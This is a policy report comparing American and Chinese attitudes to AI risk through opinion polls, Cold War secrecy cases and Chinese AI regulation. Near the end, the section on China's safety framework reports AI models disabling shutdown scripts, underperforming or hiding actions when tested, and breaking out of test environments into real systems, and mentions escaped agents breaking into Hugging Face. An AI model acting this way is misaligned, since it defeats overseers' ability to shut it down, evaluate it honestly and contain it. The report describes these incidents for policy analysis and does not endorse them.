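Pollsters have asked Americans several times to choose between safety and speed. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American competitiveness in technology. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* covers a March 2025 survey of voters, and Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) covers a May 2025 poll about what companies, rather than the government, should do. The newest figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September 2026, during the debate that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation.

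| Poll | Cautious answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Change Research, March 2025 | 62%: "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation" | 20%: fewer rules, to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if risk rises |
| Vigers and Lall, for Gallup, 2025 | 80%: keep safety and data security rules, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" | 9%: develop AI as fast as possible, even if that means fewer such rules |
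| Axios, May 2025 | 77%: go slowly and get it right first time, even if that delays breakthroughs | 23%: go quickly, even at the price of mistakes |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 86%: make companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 9%: oppose this |

Majorities favored caution in every survey, including 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats in Gallup's. The size of the majority is less certain because it varies with the wording of the question. It was smallest in Change Research's survey, which presented innovation and competitiveness as benefits of the faster option. It was largest in Quinnipiac's, which asked whether respondents supported or opposed a requirement without offering an alternative policy.

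The options on offer matter even more when polls ask about halting development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, reports in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* that 64% of adults in 2025 wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe. When Quinnipiac offered four choices about pace in 2026, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. Opinion may have shifted between the polls, but some people probably back a pause only when they aren't offered a slowdown. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report by the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, found that voters chose mandatory standards over every alternative offered. This agrees with the independent polls, though the institute also picked the alternatives.

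*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026. In it, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% of all adults said it was developing too slowly.

Few of these surveys presented the case against regulation before asking people for their views. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation did so in the summer of 2025. The university reports that respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favoured five proposals then before Congress. The result is encouraging for supporters of regulation, but the sample is a reason for caution. According to the questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025),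 the 1,202 adults came from opt-in online panels, and the response rate was 7.9%.

### Whether naming China changes the answer

Many Americans also want their country to lead in AI. In the Gallup survey, 79% called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that in spring 2025, 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of that leadership at least six out of ten. It describes the result as a "resounding yes" to the idea that America must win. Republicans and Democrats differ more on this goal than on safety. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the country to be the AI leader.

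People can want both human control of AI and success in competing with China, and the September polls only hint at how they would choose if the two conflicted. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in an AP-NORC poll rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, while slightly under half gave competition with China the same rating. Quinnipiac found that 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, but *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) notes that the survey left unclear how respondents ranked this against safety.

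In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter AI rules that might hand the lead to China, and a majority still wanted the rules, according to Swartz in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less supportive than other voters, but more of them favoured the rules than opposed them. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that would manage risks to the United States, and two in ten preferred rapid progress "to stay ahead of countries like China" (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

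In these polls, a majority still favors caution when the question mentions China. Each pollster asked every respondent the same question, so the polls can't show how many people change their answer when China is mentioned. To measure that, a researcher would have to ask one random group about rules that slow AI development, ask another the same question with a mention of China, and compare the answers.

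In an experiment from the late 2010s, the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, told a sample of Americans that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some of them then read one of three versions of a short news article. In one, a national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. In another, Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third paired a similar warning with an appeal by Stephen Hawking to common humanity.

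All respondents then rated two statements, one supporting more spending on military AI even if it worsened the race, and one supporting cooperation with China even if America lost some of its advantages as a result. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that people weakly agreed with both, and that their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). The official's appeal to stay ahead of China did little to change respondents' views. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military spending by 27%.

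That is modest evidence against the idea that talk of a Chinese threat easily sways the public. But the people who read no article had also just heard about the arms race, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of mentioning China. Respondents also weren't asked about safety rules, and they answered years before most of them could have used a chatbot.

### Opinion in China

The best comparison of Chinese and American public opinion comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between two proposals whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological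 innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. That figure is lowered by the pairs in which both proposals had the same aim, about 43% of the total. When the aims differed, respondents chose the safety proposal by roughly 61% to 39%. This preference is clear but less lopsided than Gallup's 80% to 9%, perhaps because respondents had other features to weigh and because the figure covers countries where people are less worried than Americans.

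Respondents in the United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the result wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.072). They were still among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general, and they preferred national rules written by governments rather than companies.

Surveys of Chinese AI experts on this choice are harder to find, so students at leading universities are a rough substitute. Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* reports that 80% of the students surveyed expected AI to do more good than harm, while only 6% opposed government regulation. It notes that AI optimists in other countries tend to want less regulation.

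Some of these answers are more trustworthy than others. Beijing has made AI central to its plans for economic modernisation and geopolitical competition, as Lawfare describes, and it also regulates the technology closely. Respondents who worry about who might read their answers can therefore give the official view by expressing optimism about AI and support for state control, the two attitudes that Chinese respondents express most strongly. Actual optimism and support may well be lower. The conjoint format gives some protection, because choosing a proposal with three features doesn't reveal which feature decided the choice. The weak preference for safety is therefore more believable than the enthusiasm for government authority, although a nervous respondent could still pick the government's side every time.

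Making a survey anonymous doesn't undo the effect of censorship on what people know. Someone who has never read about an AI failure at a Chinese company may sincerely believe that the risks are small. These surveys also don't measure how much risk the Chinese government accepts, since it doesn't have to follow public opinion and can shape what the public hears.

### What polls can establish about a mandate

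Public debate tends to favour survey questions that don't mention trade-offs. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites Quinnipiac's finding that 91% of Americans think it important to establish guardrails for AI. Respondents could agree without giving anything up. RAND's question about leadership also didn't mention what Americans might sacrifice to stay ahead. Many people would say yes to both questions, so each side of the dispute can claim them as supporters. Such answers do show that the public isn't hostile to regulation as such, which is useful to know when a politician claims otherwise.

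Quinnipiac's question about independent standards is better evidence because it mentions slower development, and 86% still said yes. But Quinnipiac didn't specify how much slower, so respondents may have imagined anything from two weeks of testing to a two-year delay. A legislator can't tell from this result whether voters would give up four months of a six-month lead.

Researchers could use a conjoint experiment to estimate how much delay people would accept for a given gain in safety. Respondents would choose between proposed laws, each randomly assigned a delay in months, an effect on the chance of a serious accident and an effect on the lead over China. Their choices would measure values, but could not establish whether real laws would have these effects. A respondent who chooses a law described as letting China take the lead may simply doubt that it would have that effect.

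Support for AI rules also doesn't imply confidence in the people who would write them. In early 2026, a Fox News poll found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle it well. Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release, though not which rules people wanted to keep. Independent experts were chosen by 72%, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for the companies themselves. This result is more specific than most poll findings, and it fits proposals for outside evaluators better than proposals for a large new agency.

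Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than other respondents did. Most legislators, officials and AI executives belong to that group, so they may accept trade-offs that many of the people they answer to would find reckless.

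## Earlier technology races between open and closed states

The Cold War shows how two governments behaved in an actual race, which adds to what games and polls suggest about how people might behave. The Soviet Union disclosed much less about its weapons, rockets and reactors than the United States did. Enough information has since become public to examine whether the closed state took more risk, whether the risk gave it an advantage, and how its secrecy affected American judgement.

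### A weapons programme that outlived a treaty

In November 1969 the United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme, and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of its own country's programme at the end of 1971, a few months before both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty banned the development and stockpiling of such weapons, but American and Soviet negotiators had dropped the on-site inspections in the original British draft. The Soviet programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, and its reserve plants could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

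In this case the closed state clearly took more risk. The case also supports premise 2 of the race argument, that a rival may continue no matter what a democracy does.

Any advantage the Soviet Union gained from its biological weapons is much harder to identify. Leitenberg notes that its aircraft-carried bomblets and spray tanks could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. After almost two decades of work with genetic engineering, the stockpile still consisted of unmodified strains. The weapons could have done terrible harm in a European war, but Soviet leaders could hardly use them to deter or threaten anyone while denying they had them. For the same reason, the United States gave up little through its restraint. A country would lose more by giving up a frontier AI model, which earns money and speeds up other research.

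Soviet secrecy limited what the United States knew about the biological weapons programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which reviews a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, quotes their verdict that American intelligence on the subject in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value". American and British officials learned much more in October 1989, nearly 18 years after the programme's expansion began, when the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected. Even then, President Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, though Politburo papers show that he knew about it.

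From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons research. After the 1969 announcement they used a double agent to pass on the false claim that the offensive programme was continuing in secret. Officials at the National Security Council and the CIA, who could have stopped the operation, found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. The book suggests that the deception may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that America had never ended its programme. Leitenberg's later testimony, which draws on interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, concludes that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. The surviving Soviet documents don't settle the matter.

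### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

The programme's best-known accident happened on 2 April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, worked out the date and place from interviews, graves, autopsy notes and weather records. Of the 66 patients they could map, 60 had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that began at the laboratory. Livestock died in six villages further along the same line. The wind blew in that direction for most of 2 April but hardly ever during the rest of the month.

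Published death tolls for the release vary. Meselson and colleagues list 66 deaths, while Soviet doctors who visited the United States in 1988 reported 64. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* also records witnesses' claims of about 105 deaths and an article that put the toll as high as a thousand. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who use the release as an example of a dangerous race, date it to April 1982 and put the deaths at over 100. That date is wrong, and the primary study doesn't support their toll. But the KGB confiscated the hospital records, so 66 is best treated as a minimum.

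The immediate cause was a filter that maintenance workers had failed to replace, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). Workers in any country can make that mistake, so the official response is better evidence of how closed states behave. The Soviet military did not even tell local health authorities what had happened, as Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* notes, and officials blamed contaminated meat.

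The case records give some idea of the harm the silence caused. Doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April, and at least 21 of the 66 victims were dead by the end of that day. The most common incubation period was nine to ten days. An immediate warning would therefore have given doctors about a week to hand out antibiotics before many of the victims fell ill, but residents instead got posters warning them about uninspected meat.

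Careful experts abroad disagreed about the cover story. American intelligence analysts suspected an accident by 1980 and were broadly right, although they wrongly attributed the later deaths to infected meat because they thought inhaled anthrax always acted within days. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review the evidence. He doubted the agency's explanation, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence favoured the Soviet one. He changed his mind after the Russian government let him investigate in Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. Free debate among American scientists did not settle the question while the Soviet government controlled the evidence.

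### The missile gap

Secrecy can also make a rival look stronger than it is. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and American analysts had to guess how many it would build. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) and Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* give the main estimates, and the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) gives the revised figures.

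| Date of estimate | Period it covered | Estimated Soviet force |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 ICBMs |
| February 1960, main estimate | Mid-1961 | 140–200 launchers |
| August 1960, Air Force | Mid-1961 | About 200 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | Mid-1961 | About 50 |
| September 1961, main estimate | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | Mid-1961 | About 50 launchers |

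Even the September figure was too high, and the CIA later lowered it. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the true count in 1961 at four Soviet missiles against 40 American ones.

Soviet leaders were less daring than Americans feared. In about 1958 they apparently decided to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model. Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, bluffed in February 1959 by announcing that mass production had begun.

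American analysts had little to check the boast against. They reasoned that a lack of evidence for deployment did not prove there was none. That is sensible when a rival hides things, but it meant that finding nothing could not reassure them. Defence planners needed numbers, but Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, wrote in a draft of February 1961 that the evidence was "fragmentary and equivocal" and that his staff would have preferred not to give them.

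Where evidence was lacking, self-interest shaped some of the estimates. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force, made the highest ones. In its September 1961 dissent, it cited Moscow's aggressive foreign policy as a sign that the Soviets must have many missiles.

The episode fits poorly with Condoleezza Rice's argument that democracies are good at finding their mistakes. The press and politicians spread this mistake, using leaked parts of estimates that the public could not read, and the main estimate was still in place at the presidential election of 1960. Spies and satellites corrected the mistake. The first fully successful Corona satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. Democratic pressure did help to restart the U-2 flights after President Eisenhower had suspended them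 for 16 months. Bird and Bird credit domestic demands for the truth with changing his mind.

Khrushchev's bluff gave him exaggerated prestige for a few years, but it also led the United States to build a much larger arsenal. The build-up continued after American analysts discovered that they had overestimated Soviet missile numbers. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs, most of them built after that discovery.

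Secrecy doesn't always provoke a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast the missile gap with apartheid South Africa, which hid its nuclear programme, had six weapons by 1990 and then dismantled them. Its rivals did not know enough to respond. Secret programmes seem to alarm rivals most when the states running them boast about them.

### Soviet firsts in space

The Soviet lead in rocketry was partly real. Soviet engineers launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. An American attempt failed that December, and the United States reached orbit in January 1958. A closed state had beaten an open one at advanced engineering, though not obviously through recklessness. Bird and Bird attribute the Soviet success to a long research programme that began soon after the Second World War and drew on captured German scientists and equipment. Eisenhower had not made speed a priority.

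Unequal disclosure also distorted comparisons of the American and Soviet missile programmes. American rockets failed in public, and Bird and Bird observe that these failures hid how well several American missile projects were going. The Soviet government could keep its failures secret. In October 1960 an early model of the second-generation Soviet missile exploded on its launch pad, killing dozens of people, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the rocket forces. The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash and did not admit the truth until 1989. Anyone who compared only the published failures would have concluded that the Soviet programme was more reliable. The same bias affects comparisons of AI accidents whenever one country reports more of them than another.

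### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Five days before the release at Sverdlovsk, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed a commission to examine the company that ran the plant, the federal regulator and the information the public had received. By 31 October 1979, seven months after the accident, members of both houses of Congress were questioning the commissioners about their findings (U.S. Congress, *Report of the President's Commission on the Three Mile Island Accident*, 1979). Several commissioners attached their own views to the report.

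The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that officials, the company and the press had served the public's right to information badly, though it found no systematic cover-up.

The fairest Soviet comparison is Chernobyl, which was also a civilian power station. A reactor there exploded on 26 April 1986, and the government announced the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. It then moved faster than the American commission had. Soviet experts presented their account at a meeting in Vienna four months after the explosion. IAEA's *Post-Accident Review Meeting* (1986) gives the meeting's dates as 25 to 29 August.

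The account was quick but misleading about the cause. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported that the Soviet experts conceded that flaws in the reactor had made the accident worse. But they maintained that only the operators' flagrant violations of the rules could have turned those flaws into a disaster. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the International Atomic Energy Agency's advisers adopted this view in their own report. A Soviet court later sentenced three of the plant's managers to ten years each. In 1991 a new Soviet commission put more of the blame on the design and on poor operating rules, and the agency's advisers updated their findings to reflect the new information in IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993).

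The most harmful secrecy was probably the kind that kept Soviet engineers from learning from one another. After a 1975 accident at a Leningrad reactor of the same type as Chernobyl's, the authorities set a minimum number of control rods for the core. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the fatal test at Chernobyl, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff there and elsewhere thought the rule was meant to keep power evenly spread through the core. In fact, with too few rods in place, an emergency shutdown could briefly increase the reactor's power. Dyatlov was convicted over the Chernobyl accident, so he had a motive to blame the rules, but later inquiries also found them inadequate.

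Something similar had happened in America. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and confused the operators, much as one did at Three Mile Island 18 months later. Engineers at the company that had designed both reactors saw the danger, but their warning never reached Three Mile Island. So national openness did not guarantee that a company would pass on what it knew. But Carter's commission exposed this failure within months, while the full importance of the Leningrad accident took years to come out.

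Chernobyl did far more harm than Three Mile Island, but that difference doesn't measure the value of openness. The American reactor had secondary containment, the outer structure that holds in radioactive material when a reactor fails, and the Soviet one did not. Neither accident happened in a race for a decisive technology. The two accidents are useful for comparing how countries learn from failure. The American record is better in that respect, though not by as much as the death tolls might suggest.

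### Risks that the United States took in secret

Democracies have also taken grave risks when nobody outside a programme could object. Before the first nuclear test, Trinity, the physicist Edward Teller feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues' calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Teller and others remained worried until the test was over. The scientists and their military superiors accepted the remaining risk on behalf of everyone else.

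Fear of a secretive rival drove the Manhattan Project from the start. American scientists did not know how much progress Germany had made, and it turned out to be far from building a bomb. Albert Einstein told Newsweek in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known this. When the United States tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945, Germany had been out of the war for two months, though the war with Japan continued.

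The Army did not warn people who lived near the test site about fallout. It told newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded, a story that served much the same purpose as the Soviet claim about tainted meat in Sverdlovsk. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the bomb programme also injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, nearly all without their consent, to learn how the body processes it. Few Americans paid attention until 1993, when the reporter Eileen Welsome identified several of the patients in the Albuquerque Tribune. President Clinton then appointed a committee that searched the government's records and published its findings.

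These cases suggest that a programme's secrecy matters at least as much as the type of government running it. The United States eventually exposed the plutonium injections, but only after nearly all the patients had died.

### How far the cases can be trusted

Because closed states hide accidents, counting them by type of government may not give better evidence than a few individual cases. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in a state biological weapons programme in that period, and several others as nearly certain. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders. The Soviet record may therefore be worse than is known.

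The cases also repeatedly involve the same two countries, so the effects of secrecy can't be separated from those of one-party rule, a weaker economy or military control of research. Governments ran almost all of these projects, whereas companies build frontier AI models and have commercial reasons to hide failures even in an open society. Three Mile Island is the closest match, because a private company ran the plant under a public regulator. The public got a full account of the accident only after the president appointed outsiders to investigate.

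### Secrecy that someone can later expose

The political scientist Michael Colaresi, who has compared a larger number of democracies, accepts in *A Boom with Review* (2012) that governments need some secrets in foreign policy. But leaders can use the same secrecy to hide incompetence or abuse, and citizens who suspect this may refuse to support them. His solution is retrospective oversight, in which a government can keep a secret now but knows that others can examine it later. This depends on freedom of information laws that cover national security, legislatures with the power to investigate, and a free press. Leaders who expect exposure have a reason to behave well, so the public can have some trust in them in the meantime.

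According to The Monkey Cage's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (2014), Colaresi found that democracies with strong oversight of national security win more of their crises against non-democracies than democracies that leave secrecy to the executive do. *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* reports that he also found higher military spending in states with retrospective oversight, and it examines why some democracies can mobilise their forces in secret while others can't.

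This is useful evidence against the belief that oversight must weaken a country facing a closed rival. But it compares democracies with one another and measures crises and spending rather than inventions or accidents. Strong oversight may also be more common in countries that have other advantages, such as wealth or capable officials.

*On combating the abuse of state secrecy* questions whether citizens can rely on later disclosure to detect and punish abuse, because people can't ask for a document they don't know exists and officials may still control what investigators see. Helga Hernes, who once led the Norwegian parliament's oversight committee, writes in a review of Colaresi's later book that politicians and citizens in all democracies often show little interest in knowing about covert operations.

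The timing of disclosure also matters. An inquiry seven months after Three Mile Island could still change how companies ran other reactors. The committee on radiation experiments reported 50 years after the first plutonium injection, too late to punish or deter the doctors responsible. For a technology that changes within months, Colaresi's bargain would require much earlier disclosure than most official secrets have had.

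## Chinese laws, official documents and military writing as evidence of risk acceptance

Outsiders learned much of what they know about Soviet risk-taking from defectors and from records released only after the Soviet Union collapsed. They judge China's approach to AI mainly from the regulations, technical standards, speeches and enforcement announcements that its government chooses to publish. These texts are a limited guide to how much danger China's leaders would accept, because most of the binding rules concern what a chatbot may tell the public rather than what a powerful model might do.

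### What a company must do before release

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the most important regulator for Chinese AI developers. It grew out of an office in the Communist Party's propaganda department and takes its authority from a commission that President Xi Jinping chairs. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and its rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023. Its most important AI rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI, took effect on 15 August 2023.

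Two specialists describe what these rules demand: the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, and Matt Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*. For a company that wants to offer a chatbot, the procedure runs roughly like this:

1. The company establishes whether its service is open to the public in China. The measures exempt services that only businesses, universities or the company's own staff can use.
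2. It decides whether the service could influence public opinion, as a general-purpose chatbot could. If so, it needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm. Other public services can launch without prior approval.
3. It screens the training data for forbidden content.
4. It asks the model thousands of questions on topics that range from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. The model has to give "correct" answers to at least 90% of them.
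5. It submits its assessment to the CAC. Lawyers told Zhang in December 2023 that many companies no longer needed a licence and only had to register their assessments with a local office of the regulator.
6. After launch, it labels AI-generated content and acts against users who break the law.

Approval was slow at first. Sheehan writes that some companies waited several months for an answer, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses of AI. But on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the measures took effect, the CAC approved 11 companies at once, including Baidu.

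### What changed between the draft and the final rules

The CAC published a draft of the measures on its own in April 2023. Three months later it issued the final version jointly with six other departments, including those for economic planning, science and industry. The table draws on Zhang's and Abiri's accounts of the changes.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
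| Business and research use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the public in China can't use the service |
| Prior approval | Required for all services | Required only for services that could influence public opinion |
| Accuracy | Providers must ensure that output is true and accurate | Providers must take appropriate measures |
| Illegal output | Providers must adjust the model within three months | No three-month deadline |
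| Users who break the rules | Providers must suspend or end the service | Providers may instead warn users or limit functions |
| Profiling of users | Banned | Ban removed |
| "Core socialist values" | Required | Required |

Before the final regulation appeared, O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *What a Chinese Regulation Proposal Reveals About AI and Democratic Values*, treated the draft as evidence against the race argument. Read literally, the draft would have nearly banned chatbots, because no engineer can guarantee that a model trained on vast amounts of text will never produce anything false or discriminatory. O'Shaughnessy concluded that Beijing did not share the American view that constraining AI would be a strategic blunder.

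The final measures weaken that conclusion. The draft shows that one powerful regulator was prepared to slow the industry down, but the government as a whole was less willing. Zhang infers that the agencies negotiated intensely and that the supporters of development won. She quotes a Chinese legal scholar making China's version of the race argument, that "the failure to develop AI is the biggest threat to our national security".

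Scholars disagree about how far the regulators retreated. Abiri counts only two substantive concessions, the end of blanket licensing and the removal of the accuracy clause, while Zhang lists several more. Scholars also disagree about the three-month deadline. O'Shaughnessy took it as a sign of flexibility because it gave developers time to fix a fault, but Zhang considers it a potentially immense burden because training a large model is expensive.

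The regulators dropped the guarantee of accuracy, which would have protected users, but kept the political content rules and the assessment of services that might sway opinion. They largely preserved control of speech even when it conflicted with fast development. This suggests that Chinese leaders will accept some delay to prevent a danger they take seriously, though the danger in this case was political.

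### What the rules do not reach

Regulators enforce the speech rules on a large scale. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that in one campaign they removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content, acted against over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and content that harmed minors. Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 also concern content. None of this shows whether anyone checks a model's ability to help build a weapon or break into a computer network.

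Several newer rules address concerns beyond political speech; Sheehan mentions psychological harm to users and job losses caused by AI. In 2026 regulators completed a rule on AI "companions", chatbots that simulate a friend or lover. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that the final version softened several requirements but strengthened the protection of children, including a ban on virtual partners for minors. Officials had likewise kept their main priority when they relaxed a draft in 2023.

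The exemption for internal use is a larger gap. Zhang warns that it leaves a vast range of research, experiments and industrial applications largely unregulated. Developers run their most capable models internally before releasing them, so a model could escape its operators' control before the 2023 measures applied to it. The measures also don't cover systems that the state uses out of public view. O'Shaughnessy pointed out that the draft placed duties on private companies and did not describe government use of AI, although government uses such as policing and surveillance are among the most consequential.

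China still has no general AI law that might close these gaps. A Foreign Ministry official said in August 2026 that the country was speeding up research into broader legislation. Three groups of legal scholars have published model laws, one of which would create a national AI administration, but none is binding.

### Official warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials have written a good deal, mostly in guidance, about the danger that AI might escape human control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea to a September 2024 safety framework. Its drafters said they could not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control".

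The third edition came out in September 2026. The national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, wrote it under the CAC's guidance with help from research institutes and companies. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) discusses loss of control partly as something that has begun to happen. It cites industry reports of three kinds of incident:

- Models that received an order to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and continued working.
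- Models that detected a test lowered their performance or hid what they had done.
- Models broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and intruded into real systems outside it.

The committee also warns that AI has started to speed up its own improvement and may advance faster than people can predict and control it. American safety researchers worry about much the same dangers. Because the government published this list, it can't plausibly claim later that it didn't know about them.

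The framework is weaker as evidence of restraint. It calls innovation and development the "first priority" and recommends regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials that leave companies room for error. Its list of safety risks includes foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips, so Chinese officials can cite safety to argue for faster development at home. One of the incidents it describes resembles the July 2026 intrusion in which escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The passage on incidents names no company or model, so readers cannot tell from it whether Chinese developers have had similar accidents.

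Rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, come closer to practical control. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC and other agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and said that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, high-risk sectors such as healthcare will face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves.

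The same policy aims for 70% adoption of agents across major industries by 2027. The website Geopolitechs interprets it as a plan to put agents deep into the economy and the state, including courts and public security. Deploying agents this quickly can create more opportunities to lose human control, even if the government sincerely wants to keep it.

Xi has combined the two aims. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, but also warned of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges", as Abiri records. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". Two months later the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. A government that fears a rival's models might respond by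 building stronger ones of its own.

These statements are easy to make, and they help China look responsible abroad. But the three editions of the framework describe the danger in increasingly concrete terms, and officials wrote them for Chinese developers as well as foreign readers. On balance, the texts make it hard to argue that Beijing is unaware of the risk or openly indifferent to it, though they can't show what Chinese leaders would do if caution meant falling further behind the United States.

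### American and Chinese documents compared

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of the two countries' stated worries. In April 2024 the team collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, standards, company white papers and reports that accompanied new models. Researchers who knew both languages read them line by line and sorted 430 passages by risk or method of governance. Two authors then judged each overlap independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They called an overlap strong if most of the material agreed, moderate if there were important differences, and weak if most of it diverged.

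| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
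| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The "moderate" rating for dangerous capabilities hides a difference between the American and Chinese approaches. American companies wrote about testing whether a model gives someone new power to do harm. President Biden's order on AI safeguards used an internet search as the baseline for judging how much a model would help a weapon-maker. The nearest Chinese equivalent, a set of tests by a state-linked think tank, included hazardous chemicals but at first classed them as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model could pass that kind of test by refusing to answer, even if it could give capable help to anyone who got past the refusal.

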